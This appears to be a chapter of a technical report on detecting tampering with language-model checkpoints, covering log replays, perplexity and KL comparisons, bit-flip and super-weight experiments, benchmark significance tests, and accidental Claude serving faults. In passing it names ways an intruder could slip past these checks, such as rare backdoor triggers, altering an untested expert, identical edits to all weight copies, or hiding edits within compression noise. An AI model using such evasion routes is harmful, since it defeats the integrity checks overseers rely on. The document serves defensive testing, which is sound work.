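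The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem only after 10 days, while investigating something else. Jiang and colleagues give figures from 4 to 12 days for the repair. If the developers had found the bug only at the end, they might have wasted the whole run, which used 384 processors for three and a half months.

The loss looked normal because each processor kept using its own copy. The damage would appear when the developers merged the parts into a single checkpoint, which stores only one version of each layer. The logged loss is therefore not the merged model's loss. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model and found that merging raised the validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and by 3.1% after 4,000. A replay from the merged checkpoint should reveal differences of that size, but a replay from the unmerged parts might reproduce the log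 perfectly.

In a study of 88 silent training errors drawn from bug reports, forums and developers' accounts, the users' own code and the training frameworks each caused 32% of the errors, and hardware caused 12%. The researchers then built TrainCheck, which learns rules from well-tested training programs and checks that a run follows them as it proceeds. One rule is that copies of the same layer must hold the same weights. The tool caught 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one training step. The rule about copies would also expose an intruder who changed the weights on one processor, but not one who changed every copy in the same way.

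Other studies also found that the loss reveals little about bugs. *TTrace* (2025) warns that a faulty training program can have much the same loss and gradient norm as a correct one. Wen and colleagues found 61 problems in the training of five recent models, 32 of which were silent. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed every run-level check. In one case, the software omitted the end-of-reply token from the loss, so the model did not learn when to stop. From the outside, this looks much like a targeted change because one behaviour is wrong while the loss curve is normal.

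### Normal curves, spikes and offsets

A replay that matches the log over 50 steps makes large-scale damage to the weights unlikely, along with damage to the optimizer state that would take effect within those steps. The innocent explanation for a match is that nothing has changed, or that the weights differ as harmlessly as most of Ma and colleagues' did. But the replay tests the model only on the data in those batches, so a backdoor whose trigger does not occur there may have no effect on the loss. The match also means little if the log itself comes from a sabotaged run, as it may have in the ByteDance case. A normal curve in a run still in progress is weaker evidence, because it can be compared only with a forecast.

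A brief spike suggests that something went wrong in one or a few steps and training then recovered. Large runs have many innocent spikes. The developers of BLOOM saw the loss explode repeatedly when they used a number format with too small a range, and Jiang and colleagues count 17 such explosions in the training of Meta's OPT-175B. An unusual batch can also cause a spike. Lockwood advises in *Silent data corruption* restoring an earlier checkpoint and repeating the calculation to see whether the spike returns. If it returns at the same batch, the data or the software is the likely cause. If it doesn't, a passing hardware fault is more likely, but someone may also have interfered with the run. Spikes near the end of training deserve the most attention because the model has little time left to recover.

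A lasting offset is the most suspicious of these patterns, and a replay can help locate its source. If the loss is wrong at the first step, the weights may have changed, but the tester may also be using a different tokenizer, different text or less precise arithmetic. If the setup is at fault, a trusted checkpoint replayed in it should show an offset too. If the first step matches and the gap opens afterwards, the likelier causes are the optimizer state, learning rate or data order. In a run still in progress, a planned change to the learning rate or the mix of training texts can also shift the loss permanently. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists unexpected deviations in training among the failures that give engineers no clear signal, so an unexplained offset is often just an undiagnosed fault.

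## Measuring perplexity and token probabilities on held-out text

A replay needs the original training batches, which a team testing a finished model may no longer have. They can instead measure how well the suspect checkpoint predicts a held-out text. This takes only the weights, the tokenizer and an earlier result to compare with. Researchers usually report the result as perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(correct token))

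Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss in nats. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. For small changes, each increase of 0.01 nats in the loss raises perplexity by about 1%.

### Keeping everything but the weights the same

To compare a model's perplexity with a logged score, the tester must use the same text, tokenizer, software and numerical precision both times. The text must also be split into windows of the same length, because a model predicts better when it has more preceding text to draw on. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) measured the perplexity of ten models on the same text. Gemma-2-9B did not fit in their processor's memory at the usual settings, so they used 8-bit numbers and windows of 512 tokens instead of 2,048.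 Its perplexity was 24.08, while the other nine models scored between 7 and 14, although Gemma was the most accurate of the ten on a set of science questions. The researchers warn against comparing its perplexity with the others.

Software versions matter too. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) compared 69 compressed models with their two originals, using a single software build for each original and all its compressed versions.

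If the team kept the log probability of every correct token, the tester can subtract token by token:

d = log p(reference) − log p(suspect)

The average of d is the rise in loss. The tester could also get this average by subtracting one logged loss from the other, but needs the full list to see where the rise comes from. A rise of 0.001 nats could be spread evenly over the text or come from a single page.

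Tokens in the same document share a subject, a language and usually an author, so the differences between the two models' losses on those tokens are not independent. A tester who treats a million tokens as a million separate measurements will think the result more precise than it is. It is better to average the differences within each document and compute the standard error from those averages. With 1,000 documents of equal length, whose averages have a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, the standard error is 0.01/√1000, or about 0.0003, so a rise of 0.001 nats is detectable. If the tester had instead measured the two models on different documents, whose losses might have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the standard error would be about 0.02 and the same rise would be too small to detect.

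The tester needs the standard error to judge whether the model has become worse on this kind of text in general, but may not need it to show that something has changed. If a trusted copy gives exactly the same numbers on every run, any difference is evidence that the weights or the setup changed.

### Random noise and flipped bits

Banerjee and Aarne expect random noise to cause a sharp rise in loss, but how sharp depends partly on the model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 15 million to 90 million weights, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights in proportion to the spread of their random starting values. The same noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. With enough noise, a longer-trained model performed worse than one that had trained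 for less time. This mostly helps testers, since finished models are the most sensitive. But a team that wants to know how much noise it could detect should add the noise to the checkpoint it plans to test, because an earlier one will give a different answer.

Random bit flips are another kind of untargeted damage. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, tested them on models with weights stored as 8-bit integers. They ran 1,000 trials per model, each time flipping a different random 0.03% of the bits in the main weight matrices, and counted how often perplexity rose above 100. They chose that threshold because it is above the perplexity of every undamaged model they tested.

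| Model | Bits flipped per trial | Trials with perplexity above 100 | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 0.2% | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | about 32,500 |

Most trials stayed below the perplexity threshold of 100, but a model at that level has practically stopped working. A tester with a trusted copy would look for perplexity increases of a fraction of a per cent, and millions of flipped bits would almost certainly change the token probabilities enough to notice.

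When Liu and Chen chose the bits deliberately, using the gradient to find the most harmful ones, they needed only 2 to 18 flips to push each of eight models above 100. They also traced some of the random failures to their source. In a small model, OPT-125M, 26 of 500 random trials went above 100, and in the cases they examined a single flipped bit was enough to cause the collapse. These bits belonged to weights that multiply one unusually large internal signal. A layer multiplies each input x by a weight w, so an error Δw in the weight changes the output by

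Δy = x · Δw

The large signal reached about 6, while the signals around it stayed mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same error did at least 30 times as much harm at the large signal.

In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped between one bit in a trillion and one bit in 10,000 in language models, then gave the models competition mathematics and programming tasks. At the lowest rates, the faulty answers were mostly fluent text with bad reasoning. At higher rates, the mathematical answers began to break off early or drift into another language, and at the highest rates they became meaningless strings of tokens. The change was abrupt in programming, where every corrupted answer was a meaningless string above one bit in a billion. In a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, that rate is about 112 bits.

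Liu and Chen's models usually survived far more bit flips, probably because of how they stored the weights. Flipping a high exponent bit can make a floating-point number enormously larger, whereas an 8-bit integer always stays between −128 and 127. Damage that leaves the text fluent is harder for a perplexity test to detect, and we can't tell from the programming and mathematics results how much perplexity would have changed.

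### Small edits with large effects

The number of altered weights does not reliably predict the damage. Some models have a few "super weights", single numbers without which the model cannot function. When Subramanian and colleagues set both of OLMo-1B's super weights to zero, its perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951. Zeroing just one of Mistral-7B's roughly 7 billion weights made its perplexity infinite. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not always fall as far. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but it still answered 60.5% of multiple-choice science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. Perplexity was the more sensitive test here because a model can lose the ability to write text and still rank four given answers fairly well.

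The size of the altered weights is no better a guide to how much perplexity will change. In five other models, the researchers zeroed two of the largest weights in the layers where super weights usually occur. Perplexity stayed the same to two decimal places in four of them and fell from 24.08 to 24.04 in Gemma-2-9B. The largest weights in one of these models (1.20) were bigger than OLMo-1B's (0.83). A super weight differs from other weights in that it produces a huge internal signal. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest signals in all 1,000 text samples the researchers tried. The researchers looked only at size in the five other models, so those models may have super weights too.

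Even weights that closely resemble the originals can ruin a model. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced real weights with values predicted by a simple statistical formula. The predictions were good by the usual measure of fit, but replacing one layer raised perplexity by 16%, to 26.22. Replacing nine or more layers raised it above 100,000, because small errors in each layer fed into the next.

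Zeroing one weight broke Mistral-7B, while Tanveer's backdoor altered thousands of weights without changing the most likely tokens on his test prompts. A tester therefore can't tell from the number of changed weights how much a model's behavior has changed, and still has to run the model after subtracting a trusted copy from the suspect checkpoint.

### How an average dilutes a change

Perplexity is also an average, so it depends on both how many tokens a change affects and how strongly it affects them. If an alteration adds 0.05 nats to the loss on every token, perplexity is multiplied by e^0.05, a 5.1% increase. A starting value of 10 would become 10.51, which a careful tester would notice.

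Suppose an alteration adds 10 nats to the loss on one token in a million and leaves the others unchanged. On that token, the model's probability for the correct answer falls by a factor of about 22,000. If the model was nearly certain before, it now almost never gives the right answer. But the average loss rises by only 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001 nats. Perplexity rises by 0.001%, so a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.0001. In the earlier example with 1,000 documents, this rise would be about a thirtieth of the standard error.

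The list of token-by-token differences can still reveal the change, because a difference of 10 nats is easy to spot among differences near zero. The tester should therefore look at the largest values of d as well as the average. This works only if the affected token is in the text. If it appears at random once per million tokens, a test text of 250,000 tokens has about a 22% chance of containing it. An intruder who picks a rare phrase as a trigger can make the chance much lower.

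Increases and decreases in token log-probability can also cancel. If the suspect model predicts half the tokens 0.1 nats better and the other half 0.1 nats worse, its perplexity is unchanged, just as a benchmark score can stay level while individual answers change. The largest per-token differences would show this too, if the tester has them.

### Comparing all the probabilities

Perplexity uses only one probability per position, that of the token which actually came next. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a tester with a trusted copy or detailed records can compare them all. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. With p for the reference's probabilities and q for the suspect's, it is

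KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. KL is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Testers usually average it over all positions in the text.

Suppose the reference model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the suspect model gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the first token comes next in the text, both models have the same loss, but the KL divergence is 0.3 log 3 − 0.1 log 3, or about 0.22 nats. KL is never negative, so a change at one position cannot cancel a change at another.

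Two versions of a model can have nearly the same validation loss and still often predict different tokens. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of a small model's checkpoint by a nominal 0.00001, then continued training the original and changed versions on the same batches. After 200 steps, the most likely next token differed at 35.7% of positions, while the validation loss was nearly the same. A change of that size had very little effect at a later checkpoint from the same run. After 1,000 steps, the KL divergence between the two versions was near 0.20 nats for the earlier checkpoint and about 0.0005 for the later one, but the average loss differed by at most 0.06 nats in either case.

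These models differ so much only because training continued after the change. The experiment shows that a model retrained from an earlier checkpoint can be a poor reference. If the retraining is not an exact repeat, a large KL may have nothing to do with tampering. Recorded probabilities should come from the exact checkpoint the team wants to verify.

Storing the probability of every token at a million positions takes 512 gigabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and four bytes per probability. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, kept only the 64 most likely tokens at each position and grouped the rest into a single entry. For a million positions, that takes about 512 megabytes, at eight bytes for each token's ID and probability together. KL divergence over the full vocabulary was typically 0.3% larger than KL divergence computed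 from these shortened records.

### What a given KL divergence means

Felicio measured KL for 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. Some of the alterations were random noise of the kind Banerjee and Aarne discuss. For small amounts of noise with standard deviation σ, theory predicts

KL ≈ ½ σ² tr F

Here tr F measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to changes in its weights. The formula was accurate to within 15% as long as KL stayed below 0.25 nats. Under this formula, KL grows with the square of the noise. If an intruder's noise causes a KL of 0.1 nats, noise a tenth as strong causes 0.001, and noise a hundredth as strong causes 0.00001. Whether the damage is immediately apparent depends heavily on the amount of noise, though very faint noise also does very little harm.

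A tester may want to know how many of the model's choices have changed. Total variation converts more directly into that number than KL does:

TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

In Felicio's measurements, the share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases. A total variation of 0.02 therefore means that the most likely token changes at about 2% of positions. KL is harder to interpret because an average of 0.01 nats corresponded to changes at anywhere from about 1.3% to 5.7% of positions, depending on the model and the text.

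Most of that spread comes from averaging. On school mathematics problems, where the model predicts most tokens with high probability, a few uncertain tokens account for most of the divergence, and the same average KL means fewer changed tokens than on ordinary text. A targeted change could be concentrated in the same way, so the tester should record the largest KL values as well as the average. Felicio also warns that these conversions need checking for models altered by further training, which the study did not cover, so they are more reliable for noise and compression than for a backdoor.

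KL measures how much a model's predictions have changed, but the change may be harmless. Nikolić and colleagues compared KL with benchmark scores for two models, each of which publishers had compressed to different degrees. Across all versions, a higher KL went with a lower score, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the versions closest to the originals, the correlation was 0.00 for one model and a statistically insignificant −0.24 for the other. KL still tracked the number of questions that only the original or only the compressed version answered correctly, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.55, but it didn't show which version was right more often. KL is therefore good for detecting tampering, where the tester first wants to know whether anything has changed, even though it is a weak measure of quality.

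Compression could also hide tampering, and Felicio's figures suggest how much. Storing each weight in 4 bits typically produced a KL divergence of about 0.11 nats from the original model, and as much as 0.75 in some cases. An edit that added 0.001 nats would be too small to notice against that difference, so the tester should compare a compressed suspect with a trusted copy compressed in the same way.

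### Why the same weights give different numbers

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and the total is 258. Software usually adds in a more precise format, which makes the errors much smaller, but the order can still affect the total.

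Graphics processors split long sums into parts and combine the results. How they do this depends on the chip, the software and often the number of requests in the batch, so the same prompt can get slightly different probabilities when a server is busy.

Rounding affects a comparison of the most likely tokens more than a comparison of averages. In Felicio's bfloat16 runs, the models' final scores for each token came in steps of 0.0625 to 0.25 nats. Two tokens tied for the highest score at about 1.2% of positions in a typical case and 6.2% at most. Felicio recomputed the final layer with 32-bit numbers to avoid these ties, and a tester can do the same.

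Deterministic inference removes most of the variation in probabilities between runs. The software carries out every sum in the same order whatever the batch size, which usually makes it slower. The same weights then give bit-identical probabilities on the same type of chip with the same software, so the tester can set the tolerance to zero. The tester can also save storage by keeping only a digest of all the probabilities, which is enough to show whether any of them has changed.

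Without deterministic inference, the tester can set the tolerance as in a replay, by repeating the test on the trusted copy, but with different batch sizes. A difference well above the tolerance needs an explanation, though the cause may be a new driver or a faulty processor rather than tampering.

Even if the results match to the last bit, someone may have doubled and halved weights as described in connection with replays, because doubling or halving a floating-point number normally involves no rounding.

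### Choosing inputs that respond to small changes

Some inputs respond more strongly to an altered weight than others. If f(x; w) is the model's output on input x with weights w, a small change Δw alters the output by approximately

Δf ≈ (∂f/∂w) · Δw

The tester does not know Δw, but can look for inputs where ∂f/∂w is large, so that most small changes will have a visible effect. In 2019, He, Zhang and Lee proposed this for neural networks that customers run in the cloud and cannot inspect, and called the inputs sensitive samples. They worked with image classifiers, where the tester can adjust an image a little at a time to make the output more sensitive. Text does not allow such gradual adjustments, but a tester could compute the gradient for many candidate prompts and keep the prompts with the largest gradients.

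Testers can use fewer resources by picking prompts where the two most likely next tokens are nearly tied. A small change in the weights can then reverse their order, and even a tester who sees only the model's text would notice. Rounding can also easily reverse the order, so these prompts work best with deterministic inference.

Log-probability tracking is an alternative when the tester can reach a model only through an online service that returns log probabilities. The tester sends the same short prompt many times, asks for one token each time, and records its log probability. Later they repeat the measurement and compare the averages. If rounding makes the values vary independently with a standard deviation s, and each average uses n values, the difference between the averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). With s at 0.02 nats and n at 100, that is about 0.003 nats, so a shift of 0.01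 nats would be noticeable. Each query costs very little, so the tester can repeat the check every day. But a shift may only mean that the provider has changed its hardware or software.

All these tests detect a change only if it affects the model's output on the test inputs. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many separate groups of weights, called experts, so some weights can go untested. One of the models in Nikolić and colleagues' study has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion for any one token. If no token in the test text reaches a certain expert, an intruder could replace that expert without changing any of the recorded probabilities.

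In a mixture-of-experts model, the tester can log which experts the held-out text activates and add more text until every expert has been activated. This does not help detect tampering that only shows up in response to a trigger missing from the text.

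## Running capability benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. Benchmarks directly test whether a model can still do things like work through a problem in several steps, call a tool correctly or keep to a format. Perplexity is a poor guide to these abilities. Benchmarks take longer to run than a perplexity test, though, and are often less sensitive. OLMo-7B, for example, still answered most science questions correctly after its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold.

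### Preparing the comparison

The tester starts by listing the abilities that matter to the model's users and choosing at least one benchmark for each. In their study of compressed models, Nikolić and colleagues used separate tests of programming, instruction following, tool calling, mathematics and general knowledge. A team whose customers write medical summaries in Spanish would also need a test of that task, since the model could get worse at it without scoring lower on the other five tests.

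The prompts, any worked examples in them, the maximum reply length and the program that picks the answer out of the reply must all stay the same between runs. Nikolić and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions. They prompted the model to give only its final choice, but it explained its reasoning instead. The model was generally able to answer correctly, but the marking program often couldn't find an answer in the reply and counted it as wrong. The researchers left these scores out of the model's overall result. Changing the prompt or the marking program between two runs could make the score rise or fall sharply with no change in the weights.

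Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token, which removes the deliberate randomness but not the rounding differences. In a long reply, one changed token can lead to a different final answer. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which numerical effects alone shifted the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%. Deterministic inference avoids this variation. Without it, the tester can ask each question several times and average the results.

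The suspect model and the trusted copy then answer the same questions on the same machine, and the tester saves the result for each question as well as the total. If there is no trusted copy, the next best comparison is with saved results for each question from an earlier run.

Before running the suspect model, the tester should decide how large a difference will count as a failure. Someone who picks the threshold afterwards can explain away nearly any result, for example by calling a 2-point drop normal variation, or can repeat the test until the model passes.

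### How large a change must be to stand out

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions of that kind that someone could have asked, so a score depends partly on luck. If a model's accuracy is p and the benchmark has N questions, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

Suppose the original model scored 80% on 1,000 questions. The standard error is 1.26 percentage points. If the suspect model answers a separate set of 1,000 similar questions, its score has about the same standard error, so the standard error of the difference between the scores is √2 × 1.26, or 1.79 points. The difference must be at least 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points, to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Even if nothing has changed, about one comparison in 20 will produce a false alarm by showing a difference this large by chance.

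Using the same questions both times removes much of the luck, because a hard question is hard for both models. Only the flips matter, the questions whose answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If b answers got worse and c got better, accuracy fell by (b − c)/N. When the two models are equally accurate, the standard error of that difference is

SE = √(flip rate/N)

If 5% of the answers to the 1,000 questions flip, the standard error is 0.71 points, so a change of about 1.4 points is enough to distinguish from noise. A tester who has only the two total scores can't tell how many answers flipped, so they have to use the wider threshold even if the questions were the same.

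Kübler and colleagues analyze the flips directly, using an adaptation of Quinn McNemar's 1947 test. If the suspect model is no worse than the original, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Of 50 flips, 32 or more would then be losses only about 3% of the time. A result of 32 losses and 18 gains, a net drop of 1.4 points, would therefore raise an alarm.

That version of the test detects only a fall in accuracy, which suits Kübler and colleagues, who want to know whether a faster version of a model is worse. A team that suspects tampering should also check for a rise, because an intruder who trains the model further may improve some scores. Testing in both directions raises the requirement to 33 against 17.

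The gain from pairing can be large. Kübler and colleagues compressed part of the working memory and calculations of Llama-3.1 8B, and its accuracy fell by 0.79% across several benchmarks. The drop was within the range of chance when they treated the two scores as independent, but under the paired test, a drop that large would occur by chance about once in 59,000 comparisons.

The thresholds below assume 80% accuracy and, for the paired tests, a flip rate of 5%. All figures except the number of questions are in percentage points.

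| Questions | Threshold, separate questions | Threshold, same questions | Real drop that the paired test catches four times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 20,000 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The last column is higher than the threshold because chance also affects the measured drop. If an intruder's damage lowers the model's true accuracy by exactly 1.4 points, the paired test on 1,000 questions will miss it about half the time. The paired test will miss a true drop of 1 point about seven times out of ten, and a comparison on separate questions will miss it about nine times out of ten. With a 1-point drop, a service that handles a million such questions a day would get 10,000 more of them wrong.

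### Running many benchmarks

Each extra benchmark is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a team runs 20 independent benchmarks and allows each a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 benchmarks is then tested at the 0.25% level, and the difference has to be about 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the example with 1,000 questions and 5% flips, the threshold rises from 1.4 to 2.1 points. The team gets fewer false alarms but misses more real damage on each benchmark.

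Combining the benchmarks is better for detecting broad damage. If each of the 20 has 1,000 questions, the team can treat them as a single test of 20,000 questions with a threshold of about 0.3 points. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways of combining benchmarks into one decision, and report that their tests can reliably attribute even a 0.3% drop to real damage.

Combining benchmarks can hide damage to a single ability. Suppose the model loses 5 points on one of the 20 benchmarks and nothing on the others. The combined score falls by 0.25 points and passes, but the 5-point drop exceeds the corrected threshold of 2.1 points for a single benchmark. The team can run both kinds of test and split the 5% false-positive rate between them.

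False alarms also add up over time. A team that tests one checkpoint a week at the 95% level should expect two or three a year. It should decide in advance how to check an alarm, for instance by repeating the comparison on fresh questions. If nothing is wrong, the second test will also raise an alarm only about one time in 20.

### How gains and losses cancel

A model's total score can stay the same while many of its answers change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) documented this in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, using language models that are now old, mostly from the Llama 2 and Yi families. They compressed each model in several ways, ran the original and compressed versions on the same questions, and counted the answers that flipped between right and wrong. Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5% on 1,319 school mathematics problems both before and after 8-bit compression, but 12.4% of its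 answers had flipped, 82 from right to wrong and 82 from wrong to right.

The researchers summarise their main results as accuracy changes of 0–2% with up to 13.6% flips, but the model with 13.6% flips had lost 2.4 points of accuracy. Among the compressed models that stayed within 2 points of the original on the seven main benchmarks, the highest flip rate was 11.0%.

The near balance between gains and losses is surprising, because random damage should cause many more losses than gains. A model that scores above 50% has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a wrong answer can also change to another wrong one.

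Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin, their term for the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. When the margin is small, a slight disturbance can reverse the order of the two. Margins are usually smaller when the model is wrong. On MMLU, the average margin for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. Compressing the model to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

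Their figures for that model show that, for every 1,000 questions, the original answers 632 correctly and compression makes 32 of those answers wrong. Compression also changes 49 of the 368 wrong answers, and 24 of the new answers are correct. That is about half, more than the third expected from guessing randomly among the other three options, because the right answer is often the model's second choice. With 32 correct answers lost and 24 gained, the score falls by only 0.8 points.

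Compression damages a model broadly, though unintentionally, because it changes nearly every weight. A paired test on 1,000 questions would miss this damage about four times out of five. An intruder could probably cause broad damage that the test would also usually miss, since Felicio found that small amounts of random noise disturbed the models' choices in much the same way as compression did.

Dutta and colleagues argue that perplexity can hide change for the same reason. They subtracted a compressed model's log probabilities from the original's, token by token, and found the differences spread fairly evenly on both sides of zero. They also added random noise to a model's log probabilities. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level, while the share of tokens the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61% to 22%.

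This demonstration probably exaggerates the problem. Perplexity can stay constant under so much noise only if nobody rescales the noisy values to sum to one, as a model's probabilities must. With rescaling, the noise would on average raise perplexity. The researchers present the noise as an analogy and are unsure how accurately it represents compression, but they still recommend reporting KL divergence alongside perplexity.

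### What later studies add

In 2026, Kübler and colleagues criticised two of these conclusions. Dutta and colleagues had called accuracy changes of up to 2% negligible without calculating how much accuracy could change by chance. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the 70-billion-weight model's 0.8-point drop is nearly four standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. The benchmark total had therefore detected the damage. Kübler and colleagues also point out that rounding often causes flips even in uncompressed models. Rounding may also have caused some of Command R+'s 164 flips, since the model answered after several steps of reasoning.

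But large samples do not always reveal a difference. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports tests on models that judge which of two replies is better. Rounding the weights of Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions. Of those decisions, 94 went from right to wrong and 96 from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore rose by 0.07 points, so no accuracy threshold would have caught the change.

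Nikolić and colleagues separate the number of flips from their direction. If V answers flip and a fraction f of the flips are gains, then

change in score = V(2f − 1)/N

If 50 of 1,000 answers flip between right and wrong, the score stays the same when half the flips are gains and falls by 1.4 points when only 18 are. Compressed versions with a higher KL divergence from the original model tended to have a smaller share of gains, though this pattern did not hold among the versions closest to the originals. Light damage therefore tends to change answers in both directions, while heavy damage mostly makes them worse, so a benchmark total is much better at detecting heavy damage.

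The type of damage also affects benchmark scores. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B that produced about the same KL divergence and changed the most likely token at about the same rate. One lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

For a team looking for tampering, the number of flips is often more useful than the change in score. With deterministic inference, even a single flip needs an explanation. If inference isn't deterministic, the tester can run the trusted copy twice to see how many flips to expect. Suppose the trusted copy produces 20 flips in 1,000 answers when compared with itself, and the suspect produces 50. The difference is about 3.6 standard errors, even if the 50 flips are 25 losses and 25 gains, which would leave the score unchanged. Felicio recommends counting changed decisions directly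 in regression tests between versions of a model.

### Looking at which answers changed

The tester can learn more by checking the probability the original model gave its preferred answer on each question where the answer changed. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examined four compressed versions of the model Clef-flash. On about a sixth of the questions, the original gave its preferred answer a probability below 70%. These questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed answers, depending on the version. One of the 4-bit versions changed only 11 of the 18,125 answers to which the original gave a probability of at least 90%. In a second model, with 27 billion weights, neither of the 8-bit versions changed any of 19,233 such answers.

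Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, because they take compute to run but don't help detect a drop. They cut one large benchmark by almost half and kept most of the questions that flipped. This makes sense for checking compression, but a team looking for tampering should keep some of the stable questions. Rounding and mild compression rarely change the answers to these questions, so even a few changes suggest a different cause.

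Changes to high-probability answers may point to severe damage, but 4-bit rounding can also cause them without any tampering. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) tested image-recognition models that developers had converted to 8-bit numbers. When a conversion kept the model's accuracy, 2.4% to 4.1% of its decisions changed, and the margin indicated which ones were at risk. When a conversion had broken the model, the margin no longer indicated which decisions would change. In *The Vulnerability Window*, 4-bit rounding changed 37.6% of the decisions of Qwen2.5-3B, while a simple noise model predicted 23.6%. Many of the extra changes were at margins where the noise model predicted almost none.

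This is another reason to compare a compressed suspect checkpoint only with a trusted copy compressed in exactly the same way. Some converters use sample data to decide how to round the numbers, and in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, two versions converted with different samples disagreed with each other about as often as they disagreed with the original.

### Faults that AI companies missed

Developers with far more resources than most testers have released faulty systems that had passed their benchmarks. The faults described here were accidental, but they show what these developers' tests can miss.

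Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected its Claude models. The first began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic started sending about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The second fault sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in a reply to an English question. In the third, new code exposed a compiler bug that could remove the most likely token from consideration.

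Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks and tried the changes on a small group of users first. None of this revealed the faults. Anthropic says Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that the company relied too much on noisy evaluations.

The first fault would have been hard to see in a benchmark score. Even if every misdirected request had produced a wrong answer, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests could have lowered the score by at most 0.8 points, well under the 1.4-point threshold for 1,000 paired questions. With 16% of requests affected, the score would still have fallen by only 1.6 points if a tenth of the affected answers had gone from right to wrong.

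The compiler bug was hard to detect because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A benchmark run on a separate machine, with a different number of requests at once, might never have triggered it. All three faults were in the systems that run the model, so comparing the weights with a trusted copy would not have revealed them.

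Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback until they became more frequent later that month. Its privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could examine. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations, added a test for unexpected characters, and decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

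*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to keep its replies short, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When users complained, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The earlier tests had missed a drop that a paired comparison on 1,000 questions could have detected, probably because they did not include the right tasks.

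Another fault in Claude Code affected only sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. When the user resumed such a session, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. The fault had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Anthropic fixed it after 15 days. A benchmark that starts a new session for each question would not have detected the fault, regardless of the number of questions.

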